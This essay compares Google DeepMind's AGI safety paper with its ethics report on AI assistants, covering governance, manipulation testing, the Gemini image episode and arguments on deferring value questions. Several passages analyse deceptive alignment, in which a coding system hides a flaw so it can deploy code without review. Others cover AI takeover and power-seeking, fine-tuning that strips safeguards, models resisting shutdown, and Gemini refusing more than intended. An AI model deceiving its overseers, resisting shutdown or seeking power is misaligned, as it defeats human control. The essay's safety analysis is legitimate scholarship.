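The safety paper has 30 authors and the assistants report has 57. Four people worked on both: Zachary Kenton, Victoria Krakovna, Allan Dafoe and Sébastien Krier. Gabriel is not an author of the safety paper, and neither Shah nor Dragan helped write the assistants report.

The four have more influence than their number suggests. Kenton led two of the main experiments on debate. Krier also worked on the quilt paper and *Distributional AGI Safety*. Dafoe helped to develop the idea of structural risks, and Shah and colleagues cite his 2019 work with Remco Zwetsloot when they explain it. He also signed the Shah paper, which puts structural risks out of scope, so the authors evidently knew what they were leaving out.

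The groups have also worked together on smaller projects. Sophie Bridgers, who co-wrote the safety paper, and Arianna Manzini, who co-led the assistants report, both worked on the *Nature* paper about testing moral competence. An earlier example is Sparrow, a chatbot DeepMind described in 2022. Its team included Gabriel and Laura Weidinger, as well as Rory Greig, who later worked on the safety paper. They wrote rules for the chatbot, asked people to try to make it break them, and trained it on the results. After training, Sparrow broke a rule in 8% of such attempts. The same team chose the rules and trained the model to follow them, a kind of cooperation missing from the two later documents.

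Shared authorship is weak evidence of shared thinking, because people can each write a chapter of a long report without discussing the others. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* puts value alignment, safety and malicious use in separate chapters of about a dozen pages each, but its summary connects them. It warns that more autonomous assistants could cause accidents by misinterpreting instructions and could be more dangerous if misused. Gabriel and his colleagues offered the four-party account partly as an answer to these safety problems, but the safety paper does not use it.

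### What the two groups cite

Shah and colleagues cite the assistants report twice, both times in their list of structural risks, once for the worry that AI companions could distract people from real relationships and once for the worry about value lock-in. They also cite the Sparrow paper and Anthropic's paper on constitutional AI, so they were familiar with attempts to train models on written principles, but they do not cite Gabriel's 2020 paper on values or the STELA study of community rules. They use the assistants report to identify problems for others to solve, not to choose a target for training.

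A reasonable explanation for this is that a paper about how to train a model to follow any policy does not need to discuss which policy is best.

The explanation works less well for the safety paper's discussion of AGI's benefits. Shah and colleagues argue that AGI could raise living standards, speed up science and give more people access to expert help. They conclude that giving up such benefits would require significant evidence, and that when a safeguard would limit these benefits, developers should weigh its advantages against its disadvantages. They cite an estimate that each dollar spent on innovation returns at least $4 to society on average. That average doesn't show who receives the $4, since it would be the same if nine people in ten gained nothing and the tenth gained $40.

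Someone who cares most about the worst-off might accept a costly safeguard that someone who cares about total wealth would reject. The safety paper's cost-benefit analysis would require a position on this. The assistants report's chapters on access to AI and on its economic effects would have been useful here, but the safety paper does not draw on them.

Citations in the other direction are also scarce. The assistants report could not have cited the safety paper, which appeared a year later. Of the later work on societies of agents, *Distributional AGI Safety* cites the safety paper, but the quilt paper does not.

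### Testing a model or studying its users

The two groups also disagree about what a developer has to examine. Shah and colleagues trace misalignment to a faulty specification, where the training data or rewards encourage the wrong behaviour or leave too many goals open. Because they treat the specification as a property of the AI system, they conclude that examining the model is enough to assess misalignment on a given input. For misuse, mistakes and structural risks, they think a developer also has to look at how people use the system.

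*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* describes an "evaluation gap" in which existing tests concentrate on the model and can miss failures that appear only when an assistant is part of a larger system of people and institutions. It therefore calls for research on how people interact with assistants, how assistants interact with one another, and how they affect society.

Suppose a companion app learns to end each conversation with a question because questions keep people talking. Each question is friendly and harmless, but after six months many users have stopped calling their friends. Researchers who examined the model might well find that it has learned to prolong conversations, but discovering the harm would require studying the users. If the designers would reject this effect on users, the app is misaligned under the safety paper's own definition.

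The safety paper's claim is therefore more plausible for some failures than for others. An expert can recognise the harm from the code alone if a model hides a flaw in it, but researchers need to follow a person for months to detect that a model is slowly changing what that person wants from life. The long-term trials that Gabriel and his colleagues have proposed would give safety researchers evidence they cannot get from the model.

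### Who writes Gemini's rules

The safety methods assume that the designers already have a policy for the model's behaviour. Google has published parts of such a policy for Gemini in several places.

Google's most general guidance is its AI Principles, which since February 2025 have had three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. In them, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The policy guidelines for the Gemini app are more specific. Under them, the app should be as helpful as possible while avoiding outputs that could cause real-world harm or offence, including threats to child safety, instructions for dangerous activities, harmful factual errors and incitement to violence. Google also publishes short reports, called model cards, that compare each new model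 with its predecessor on tests of harmful content, tone and unjustified refusals.

These documents give outsiders a fair idea of what Google wants, but say much less about what should happen when two aims conflict. For example, a cartoonist might ask Gemini for jokes about a religious leader who is running for president. A good joke would help the cartoonist but offend some believers. The guidelines favour both being helpful and avoiding offence, so they do not settle the case. A person rating Gemini's answers during training has to settle it, presumably with more detailed instructions.

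Google has not published those instructions in full. The guidelines also leave out who drafted and approved them, how the company resolves disagreements among raters, and whether an ethics researcher can block a rule. OpenAI's *Model Spec* and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are much longer than Google's guidelines and explain more about how a model should handle conflicts. Critics therefore have a more detailed standard to test a model against, although the documents do not prove that a model follows them.

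It is unclear from Google's published rules whether Gabriel's team had a large role in shaping them or almost none. The same aims could have come from lawyers, product managers or public relations staff, since many companies that have never employed a philosopher would also want a helpful and inoffensive assistant.

### The Frontier Safety Framework

The safety paper's connection to Google's rules is much easier to trace. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out how the company assesses severe risks from its most advanced models, and it refers readers to the safety paper for safeguards against misuse and misalignment. Version 3.1 of the framework appeared on 17 April 2026 and was still the latest listed in July.

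The framework sets critical capability levels, each the minimum ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm if nobody took precautions. One level, for instance, is for models that help attackers enough with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional severe harm. Evaluators run tests with an alert threshold meant to give them notice before a model reaches a level. If a model reaches one, the company applies safeguards, tests them, and writes a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must accept this argument before an external release. Version 3.1 introduced lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe.

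The safety paper defines misuse by the developer's intent, while in the framework Google DeepMind refers to "threat actors" who use a model's abilities to cause harm. For misalignment, the company uses the tracked level to assess whether it can rule out a model "significantly undermining human control". Both tests depend less directly on what the developer wants. But the company still decides who counts as a threat actor, and it is unlikely to include its own customers or managers.

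The framework does not try to solve structural risks in general, but it calls for stronger safeguards on one ability that could make them worse. It sets critical levels for models that greatly accelerate AI research, partly because such models could reduce society's ability to manage AI risks of every kind. One level applies when a model could replace any team of Google researchers working on AI capabilities at roughly the same cost.

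The safety paper leaves it to society to decide which harms count as severe, but in the framework, the company's "appropriate governance function" decides whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. Google DeepMind admits that such assessments are often partly subjective, and says that safeguards should be in proportion to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation". It may consult governments or outside experts, but this process doesn't give the public a vote on how much safety to trade for innovation. Google DeepMind aims to inform the authorities if a model poses a serious risk to public safety that the company has not reduced.

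The framework also lets evaluators consider what rival models can do. Suppose Google's model would lead to 8 successful cyberattacks a year if it were the only one available, and a rival's model would lead to 10. Since most attackers need only one model, the two together would lead to 11. If the rival's model is already public, releasing Google's adds 1 attack, which may seem acceptable. The rival could argue much the same, because withdrawing its model would prevent only 3 attacks, although withdrawing both models would prevent all 11.

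Each company can truthfully say that its own model adds little to the risk, so the total risk is a structural problem. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its safeguards will protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. Judging a model by the risk it adds is sensible for one company, but it also allows the least careful developer to lower the standard for the others.

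### Harmful manipulation

Safety and ethics researchers both study manipulation. The assistants report has a chapter on influence, and Gabriel later wrote about AI systems that exploit people's emotions. The safety paper lists among its risks criminals who trick people into giving up secrets and cheap political persuasion that could destabilise democracies. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the framework (Google DeepMind, 2025).

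The critical level covers a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, causing additional harm on a severe scale. In the framework, Google DeepMind calls this level exploratory because research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage. It recommends only moderately strong protection against theft of the model because it expects such harm to develop fairly slowly and thinks society could defend itself in other ways.

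The framework covers a narrower range of manipulation than the one that worried Gabriel and his colleagues. If a political group uses Gemini to mislead a million voters, the framework applies. If a model deceives the people who supervise it, the rules on misalignment may apply. But if an assistant flatters lonely customers to keep them paying, there may be no threat actor and no harm on a severe scale. The company would have to handle that case under its other rules, where the published guidance is less precise.

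Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that a company representative, when asked how Google was limiting the danger, described a new set of tests that includes human participants. A study that Google DeepMind (2026) announced in March 2026 used such tests. Researchers first recorded participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned them to a comparison group without AI, a group that used a model the researchers explicitly steered, or a group that used a model they did not explicitly steer. The researchers then measured attitudes again, observed what participants did, and told them the study's purpose.

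The study measured efficacy, which is how well manipulation works, and propensity, which is how readily the model attempts it. The difference matters because the two groups of researchers worry about different situations. Suppose model A attempts manipulation in 40% of ordinary conversations and succeeds in 5% of those attempts, while model B attempts it in 2% and succeeds in 50%. Model A is worse for ordinary users, because it would successfully manipulate them in 2% of conversations, compared with 1% for B. But a criminal who can make either model attempt manipulation every time would succeed in 5% of conversations with A and 50% with B.

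The framework mainly addresses criminal misuse, so efficacy is its most important measure. Propensity matters more for an AI companion that has learned to flatter people without being asked. A company could address both concerns with one set of experiments that measures both, which makes manipulation the most promising subject for joint work. Researchers still need to define when influence becomes manipulation before they can count attempts, and "The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" tried to provide a definition.

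### The Gemini image episode

In February 2024, users asked Gemini for pictures of German soldiers from 1943 and received images that included Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Other users found that it refused to draw white people. On 22 February Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Sundar Pichai told staff that some of the responses had shown bias and were unacceptable. Google began to restore the feature that August with a newer image model.

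Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had wanted general requests, such as one for someone walking a dog, to produce a range of people because Gemini had users all over the world. It had also wanted specific requests, such as one for a white vet, to produce what the user asked for. He said Gemini went wrong because its training had not accounted for requests where a range made no sense, and because the model had become much more cautious than the company intended.

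On this account, the pictures of soldiers were a technical failure. The model's training led it to do something its designers did not want. If the pictures caused harm, they would count as misalignment under the safety paper's definition, though the harm would be far less severe than the kind the paper addresses. Better training could fix the problem, because almost everyone agrees that a picture of soldiers in 1943 should be historically accurate.

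But much of the public argument was about the policy itself. Some critics objected to any attempt to adjust who appears in pictures, while others thought that a model without adjustment would repeat the stereotypes in its training data. Better training cannot settle this disagreement, as a simple request shows. Suppose a user in a country where 10% of nurses are men asks for four separate pictures of a nurse. Google could choose any of three rules:

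| Rule | Average number of men in four pictures | Chance that all four show women |
|---|---|---|
| Show the most common case | 0 | 100% |
| Match the country's workforce | 0.4 | 66% |
| Show men and women equally often | 2 | 6% |

An image model that always picked the likeliest picture of a nurse could show only women. A second rule, matching the real share of men in nursing, requires choosing a country and means that most users will see no male nurses, so it is less neutral than it may look. A third rule, showing more men than the real share, might encourage boys who are thinking about nursing, but it gives a false impression of the profession. A model could follow any of these rules perfectly, and people would still have reason to complain.

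The four-party account helps identify who has a stake. The user may want a realistic picture, or may not care. Male nurses, who may not be users, may want others to know they exist. Google wants to avoid another scandal. The account does not show which rule is fair to all of them. The methods DeepMind researchers have tested for choosing principles could help, since a group of people could discuss the three rules and vote on them. Google gave no sign of having done this. It decided on a policy, withdrew the feature when the public objected, and then decided on a policy again.

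Gemini could also ask the user, which works well when the user knows what they want. A teacher making a poster could say that two of the four nurses should be men. But most people who want a picture of a nurse will not answer a series of questions first, so Gemini still needs a default.

### Weapons and the US military

Google has also deliberately changed its intentions. In 2018, after staff protested against the company's work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, Google published AI Principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. On 4 February 2025, Google published new principles without the list. The second version of the Frontier Safety Framework came out the same day, according to Google DeepMind's version history.

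Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, explained the new principles in a blog post. They pointed to global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. They also said that companies and governments that share values such as freedom and respect for human rights should work together on AI that supports national security, among other goals.

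Suppose an army uses a Google model to rank the people in drone footage as possible targets. Google's 2018 principles banned this use, so it would have gone against the developer's stated intent, and any resulting harm would have counted as misuse under the safety paper's definition. The 2025 principles contain no such ban. If Google approved the work, the same harm would no longer count as misuse, even though the people in the footage would be in just as much danger.

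In 2026 Google went further and made an agreement with the US military. Such a contract makes armed forces authorised users, who are presumably not "threat actors" under the framework. To judge how far Google's intentions have changed, outsiders would need to know which uses the agreement permits, whether Google can see how the military uses its models, and whether Google can withdraw them.

People can reasonably disagree about whether these changes were wrong. Supporters might say that democracies have a right to defend themselves, and that an army that can't buy from careful suppliers will buy from careless ones. Opponents might say that the 2018 list was valuable because it did not depend on who was in government or what rivals were doing.

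A corrigible model, one trained to accept its developer's corrections, would follow the 2018 policy until the company replaced it, and then follow the new one. Those who approve of the new policy will see this as a strength, but an employee who joined DeepMind because of the old pledge might see it as a danger.

### Reports of Gabriel's influence

The most direct evidence that ethics research has affected Gemini comes from journalists. In June 2026 the *Guardian* published a profile of Gabriel. TNW's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind* summarises it and reports that, partly because of his work, Google trains its models not to pretend to be people. This fits the assistants report's concern about human-like features, and the rule is specific enough to test, for example by asking Gemini whether it had a childhood.

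Huxiu makes two broader claims, about internal use of the four-party account and influence on Gemini's training. TNW's summary describes the account and the work on flattery but repeats neither claim. The two articles should not count as independent evidence, because both retell a profile, probably the same one. Neither identifies a training document or decision that would show how large the influence was.

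Even so, given the reports, the ethics research has probably had some effect. A rule against pretending to be human also has a commercial cost, since some people would enjoy a companion that claimed to live a human life. If Google adopted the rule partly because of Gabriel's arguments, research on values has changed at least one thing that Google trains its models to do.

According to TNW, the profile presents commercial pressure as the real test of such influence. Hassabis has described the competition between AI companies as "wartime", and much of Google's future now depends on DeepMind. Helen King, who sets DeepMind's responsible AI strategy and is an author of the assistants report, compared her job to that of a knife maker, who cannot control how people use a knife but can cover the blade and warn them.

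Comparing an AI company to a knife maker suits some kinds of misuse, but it understates what the company can do. A knife maker has no contact with a knife after selling it, while Google usually runs Gemini on its own computers, where it can monitor requests, refuse some of them and change the model quickly. Google also decides how Gemini behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it. For example, whether Gemini flatters a lonely user depends on how Google makes the product, and a warning label would be a poor way to address the problem.

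### The DeepMind Institute

The DeepMind Institute has published both safety and ethics research since September 2026. It opened with an introduction by Hassabis, Manyika and Shane Legg. Its leaders include Legg, who co-wrote the safety paper, and Manyika, who co-wrote the assistants report.

Alongside the essays by Shah and Dragan and by Stephen Cave, the institute published one in which Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas assess eleven policies for dealing with the economic disruption that AI may cause. In another, Hassabis proposes testing advanced models in a way that would support innovation and reward responsible behaviour. None of these essays is by Gabriel, and no safety researcher has yet written one with an ethicist, so readers can compare the two kinds of work on one website but have to make the connections themselves.

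The institute's disclaimer lets researchers criticise company policy, but it also means that an essay on fairness does not commit Google to anything. Readers who want to know what Gemini will do have to consult the app's guidelines and the model cards.

The introduction says that Google's researchers and others "will not always agree". Curi reports that it also says society needs broad debate to reach a consensus on how to handle AGI. Leibo and his colleagues would probably question the goal of consensus, since they expect disagreements about values to last.

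Manyika told Curi that he did not know how to think about safety and responsibility country by country, because people everywhere will use the technology. He is surely right about a model that could help start a pandemic, since a weak rule in one country would endanger all the others. It is less clear that everyday uses, such as writing a wedding toast, need a worldwide standard.

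## Whether value questions can wait

A company can postpone minor rules about how a model should behave, but it cannot train a model without any values, and Shah and colleagues never suggest doing so. Under their plan, a model should avoid severe harm, follow the policy its designers have given it, and accept correction. People who want value questions to wait are therefore asking for a few values now and more later, perhaps chosen by someone other than the developer.

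### The case for waiting

Whichever values an AI is meant to follow, its developers need a reliable way to instill them. Shah and colleagues describe a system that writes software and earns a reward whenever the company deploys one of its changes. The system learns to pursue deployment, which at first looks the same as trying to write good code. Once the programmers trust it and check its work less, it submits a change with a hidden flaw that later lets it deploy code without review. A hospital and an arms dealer would have equal reason to fear such a system, because neither would get what it asked for.

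Shah and colleagues call this deceptive alignment, and it is the risk that worries them most. They think it requires a flawed reward, which is very common, and an ability to plan, which they consider very likely to come with more capable models. It also requires the system to pick up a harmful long-term goal that its training failed to rule out. They rate this last condition as somewhere between very unlikely and plausible, because they had not yet seen such a failure produce a long-term goal. If such goals prove rare, technical work on alignment becomes less urgent.

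Time may also be short, and Shah and colleagues use a simple growth model to show why. Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of computers c. If A is the efficiency of the software, then

dA/dt = θ c^λ A^γ, where γ = λ − β + 1

Here θ is a constant, λ measures how much extra research effort helps, and β measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. If λ is larger than β, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last. With γ at 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. If the first took a year, the formula would reach infinite efficiency in under eight years, so it must stop describing reality before then. With γ at 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before.

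Shah and colleagues cite estimates of λ/β of 0.83 for computer chess, which has the best data, and typically above 1 in other fields, though these are too uncertain to rule out a value below 1. The model leaves out the large experiments that researchers need, which biases its estimate of speed upward, but it also assumes that nobody builds new computers, which biases the estimate downward. Shah and colleagues conclude only that runaway progress is plausible.

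A company also lacks the standing to choose values for everyone. Nobody elected Google's staff, and its users live in many countries and have never agreed on a morality. Even a developer that modestly leaves the larger questions to others may be choosing values, because training methods favour some values over others, as Gabriel has argued. A company's lack of standing is a good reason for it to decide as little as possible and to say openly what it has decided.

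The remaining argument starts from the complexity of human values. Suppose a full list of them had 20 items, and a developer had a 95% chance of getting each one right. The chance of getting all 20 right would be about 36%. An error might do little harm in a weak system, but a powerful system that ran a city by the list would give up any amount of a missing good for a small gain in the others. If the list left out quiet, the system might send lorries past people's bedrooms all night to make deliveries slightly cheaper.

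In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) give a reason to expect such errors to be harmful. People need very specific conditions to flourish, so most goals a powerful system could have would be bad for them. A system that follows its overseers' current wishes and accepts correction seems safer, because the residents can complain about the lorries and the city can change the instructions.

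Shah drew a related distinction in a series of essays on value learning that he began in 2018, before he joined DeepMind. In narrow value learning, a system learns only what people want in a particular setting. In ambitious value learning, which leaves much less room for error, researchers try to infer an account of human values that a superintelligent system could safely maximise.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also distinguish static alignment, in which a system shares people's current goals, from dynamic alignment, in which it adapts as those goals change. A final list of values can provide only static alignment, so even a list that was perfect when written would fail residents who came to care about quiet ten years later.

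This is a convincing argument against giving an AI system a final list of values, but DeepMind's ethicists do not want such a list either. Gabriel wants any process for choosing principles to allow for the possibility of widespread moral error. The argument favours a correctable system, and people can build one while others work out which corrections it will need.

When the safety paper came out, some readers doubted that its technical methods would work. One objected that debate seems circular, because the debaters would already have to care about the truth. The reply was that the rules should make honesty the winning strategy whatever the debaters care about, although training does not always find that strategy. Another reader liked the plan but doubted that the company's leaders would accept even moderately costly safety measures. This matters for deferring value questions, because a company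 that puts technical work first has to be willing to pay for it. The reader's doubt should ease if Google held back a profitable model for months because its safety case had failed.

### When the developer wants power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that an AI system that obeys its developer could help the developer seize power. Seizing a country has always taken the cooperation of many people, and any of them might refuse or talk. If a plot needs 1,000 people, and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody exposes it is about 1 in 23,000. If AI systems could do the work of all but 20 of them, that chance would rise to 82%.

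Better alignment would make those systems more useful to the plotters, and the safety paper's definitions of misuse and misalignment would not cover the harm.

Someone who would put technical safety work before value questions can answer that an AI system nobody controls is worse than one the wrong person controls, because a dictator needs a habitable planet and will eventually die. How reassuring this is depends on whether AI could keep a regime in place after its founder's death. It also depends on one's values, since someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship is almost as bad as extinction will find little comfort in it.

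The two dangers also make each other worse. A leader who replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems removes many of the people who might have noticed that the systems had goals of their own. So even a safety team that cared only about misalignment would have a reason to guard against its own company's leaders.

The team could start with a rule that the model must not help anyone, including the chief executive, to take power illegally. People with very different moral views could accept this rule, so it does not require a theory of human values. But a corrigible model would drop the rule if the developer told it to. Protection would have to come from outside the model, for instance from a requirement that several people, at least one of them independent of the company, approve any change to the model's policy.

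People who agree about how bad a coup would be may still disagree about whether a safety team or a government should prevent it. To help them decide, a company could train some models to secretly favour one executive, mix them with ordinary models, and ask outside auditors to find them. If the auditors found nearly all of them, it would be reasonable to leave more of the problem to regulators who can order audits. If they missed half, regulators would lack a reliable tool, and technical researchers would have good reason to work on the problem now.

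### Whether alignment makes misuse easier

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make a more general argument, which covers users and thieves as well as the developer. They reason that an AGI far more capable than any human may try to take control from humanity if it is misaligned, because power is useful for almost any goal. If it is aligned, it does what some people want, and those people may want to rule everyone else. A badly misaligned system would be of little use to a would-be dictator, because it would not reliably carry out a plan with many steps.

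They consider two objections to the first half of this dilemma. One is that extreme power may not serve a system's goal any better than a moderate amount, especially if it is hard to seize. They reply that a vastly superior system might seize it easily, and that extra power helps much more with a goal that has no limits in time or space, such as maximising pleasure, than with a goal like having fun tonight. The other objection is that an AGI might act on a set of habits instead of pursuing one goal consistently. They think such a system could probably still plan, and that some of its habits could involve seeking power. They claim only that the danger is credible, and say that establishing it would take extensive evidence.

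The second half of the dilemma depends on whom the system serves. A system aligned with one group may ignore everyone else, while one aligned with every being that has moral claims would leave nobody out. The choice of whom to align it with, which the safety paper leaves to others, therefore partly determines how dangerous successful alignment would be.

In practice an inclusive target offers less protection, because whoever can retrain a system can change its target. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point to research in which a tiny amount of further training removed a model's safeguards. They go through several techniques that could help a wrongdoer:

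- **Learning from feedback.** Training a model to be helpful and honest also makes it a better source of dangerous information. The developers of constitutional AI acknowledged that their method makes harmful systems easier to train.
- **Representation engineering.** Researchers change a network's internal activity to make the model more honest, for example. The same technique can make it less honest.
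- **Corrigibility.** A system that lets people correct its goals also lets them give it bad ones.

The tradeoff is not inevitable. Robustness research tries to keep a model's existing behaviour stable when the model meets unfamiliar or hostile inputs. It could make a model harder to trick without giving anyone a new way to steer it. AI control, which limits the damage a misaligned system can do, also looks promising. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call for a programme of "worst-case AI safety" to look for ways to prevent an AI takeover without giving anyone fine control over a system's behaviour. They also favour measures that should reduce both dangers, such as slowing the race between companies, making developers liable for harm, and giving outsiders full access to assess a model before release.

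Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that nobody could redirect a perfectly robust system, even if its makers had chosen its goals badly. The better a developer protects a model against tampering, the more it matters that the developer chose its goals well at the start, which weakens the case for waiting.

Alignment can still be worth pursuing even when it makes misuse more likely. For example, a hypothetical technique might cut the chance of an AI takeover from 10% to 3% but raise the chance of catastrophic misuse from 1% to 5%. If the two outcomes are equally bad and cannot both happen, the total chance of catastrophe falls from 11% to 8%, so the technique is worth using. If it instead raised the chance of misuse to 9%, the total would rise to 12% and the technique would do more harm than good.

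Shah and colleagues can reply that they already work on misuse. They propose to limit dangerous abilities to vetted users, monitor for suspicious requests, and restrict how many people can access a model's weights on their own. They would also use AI to strengthen society's defences, for example by quickly fixing flaws in the software that runs power stations. These measures address much of the worry about users and thieves but less of the worry about designers, which is why Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want safety tests to cover misuse by the people who build the system.

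Both authors stress that the size of the tradeoff is an empirical question. Researchers could take a model before and after alignment training, remove the safeguards from both versions, and measure how much each helps a team with a simulated harmful task. If the aligned version helped no more than the other, there would be less reason to worry about technique. If it helped far more, a developer that published its alignment methods would need to explain why the benefit outweighed the danger.

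### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their future through small improvements in AI, even if no system ever tried to take power.

They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need them. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending in the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. A government that relies on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep those citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI does the work and AI companies pay the taxes, that reason weakens.

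Competition would drive the change. A firm that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose to a faster one that lets AI decide. Students may stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, leaving employers with fewer skilled people and a stronger reason to automate. AI companies could then use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, putting pressure on the institutions that might have slowed the process.

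Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. As an example of the relative kind, suppose people control 70 of 100 units of spending, and the economy then grows tenfold while their spending rises to 105 units. They are 50% richer, but their share has fallen from 70% to 10.5%, and most of the economy no longer responds to what they want. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and many people cannot afford necessities even though the economy is booming.

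Each AI system in this story might do exactly what its owner asked, which is why Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. They add that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop the process.

Shah and colleagues cite this work in their list of structural risks, which they think develop slowly enough that "in principle there is plenty of time to counteract" them. That is the best reason for a safety team to deal with sudden dangers first. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that time is useful only to people who still have the means to act. Workers, for example, achieve nothing by striking once their employer no longer needs them.

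Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that the decline would be so smooth. He objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but none that holds the process back, even though societies notice what is happening to them and organise, protest and fight. He borrows an image from Alex Roland, who has written on the history of military technology. An invention opens a door, and people decide whether to walk through it. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives.

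Jedlička is probably right that people would not lose their jobs and influence without a struggle. But Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and they explain why that might fail. Jedlička's account is not especially reassuring either, since a major conflict can leave a society worse off. Still, the prospect of such a struggle makes the future less predictable, which weakens any confident forecast of permanent decline.

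Part of this dispute is about facts that people can track over the coming years. If workers' share of income fell sharply in several democracies, and voters repeatedly demanded a remedy without getting one, anyone who trusted society to react in time should worry. If governments taxed the new wealth and citizens kept their influence even as paid work declined, Kulveit and colleagues' argument would lose a central step.

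The dispute also involves values, which economic data cannot settle. In the relative version, people are richer than before, so someone who cares only about living standards may see no catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues see an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer choose how to use its resources.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that society would have to manage much of this risk downstream, through how it integrates AI and meets people's needs. A developer's safety team cannot set tax policy, so Shah and colleagues have a sound reason to leave most of the remedies to others, though less reason to assume that those others will have plenty of time.

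### Who defines safety

In 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson objected to letting AI companies define safety without the people whom AI affects. Suppose a housing office uses a model to rank applicants for council flats. The model cannot help anyone build a weapon and has never deceived its overseers, so it has passed every test for severe harm. But it ranks people with irregular incomes too low, so a cleaner with three part-time jobs waits two more years for a flat. The system is not safe by her standards, but nobody asked her what the tests should cover.

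The company could reply that a team that tried to both prevent pandemics and correct housing lists would do both jobs badly. The housing office has its own duties to applicants, and other teams at the company handle ordinary unfairness. This is a fair defence of specialisation, but it works only if somebody actually does the other job and the cleaner can find out that a model ranked her. As a modest first step, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that companies publish enough about their training to show how they balance their own interests against those of users and outsiders.

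Some supporters of wider participation think it would produce better decisions. A company could test this before a release by asking its own experts and a group of affected people to list the harms they expect, then recording what happens over two years. If the affected people foresaw serious harms that the experts missed, defenders of expert control should accept that safety teams need outside help from the start. The demand for impartiality in the STELA discussions suggests that affected people could foresee such harms. If the experts' list was just as complete, consultation would be harder to justify on these grounds.

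Others think that people are owed a say in the rules that govern them, even if their say doesn't improve the rules. An experiment in which experts chose better rules would give them no reason to change their minds, just as evidence that a government rules wisely would not persuade a believer in democracy to give up voting. Someone who rejects their view would have to argue about what people are owed.

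### Whether early choices will harden

Waiting is safe only if people can still change the answer later. Developers may reuse the same guidelines and collections of human judgements for years because new ones are expensive. They can also use one model to judge the answers of the next, which may pass on the first model's leanings without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a model is equally likely to favour either side of a moral dispute, and each generation of training multiplies the odds in favour of one side by 1.5. After five generations, the model would favour that side by about 7.6 to 1, or 88% of the time.

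Errors don't necessarily accumulate in this way. A more capable model may be better at finding its predecessor's mistakes, so developers could use each generation to correct the last. Replacing a model's policy is also much easier than amending a constitution, and developers can change their minds quickly, as Google did over Gemini's pictures of people and its own list of banned applications.

Research on removing safeguards supports the same conclusion. If a little extra training can undo a model's careful habits, it can probably undo a moral leaning as well. This makes misuse more worrying but lock-in slightly less so. Making models more robust to tampering would reduce the risk of misuse, but it may also make well-meant revisions harder.

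Value choices may become hard to reverse more because of the people and institutions around a model than because of the model itself. Users grow attached to an assistant's manner, firms build products on its rules, and a government that benefits from a default may oppose changing it. Researchers could test how serious this is by tracking what happens when developers try to revise rules that outsiders have shown to be unfair. If revisions usually went through within months, it would be reasonable to leave many value questions until people understood them better. If developers kept such rules because customers depended on them, waiting would look much riskier.

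The prospect of rapid progress is one of the main reasons to work on technique first, because researchers may have little time. It is also a reason to start choosing principles early, even if most safety researchers should spend their own time on technique. If AI systems took over AI research and several generations of models arrived within a year, a public process that needed two years to choose principles would finish after those models were in use. Someone who expects decades of steady progress can more safely leave the principles until later, but has less need to put technique first.
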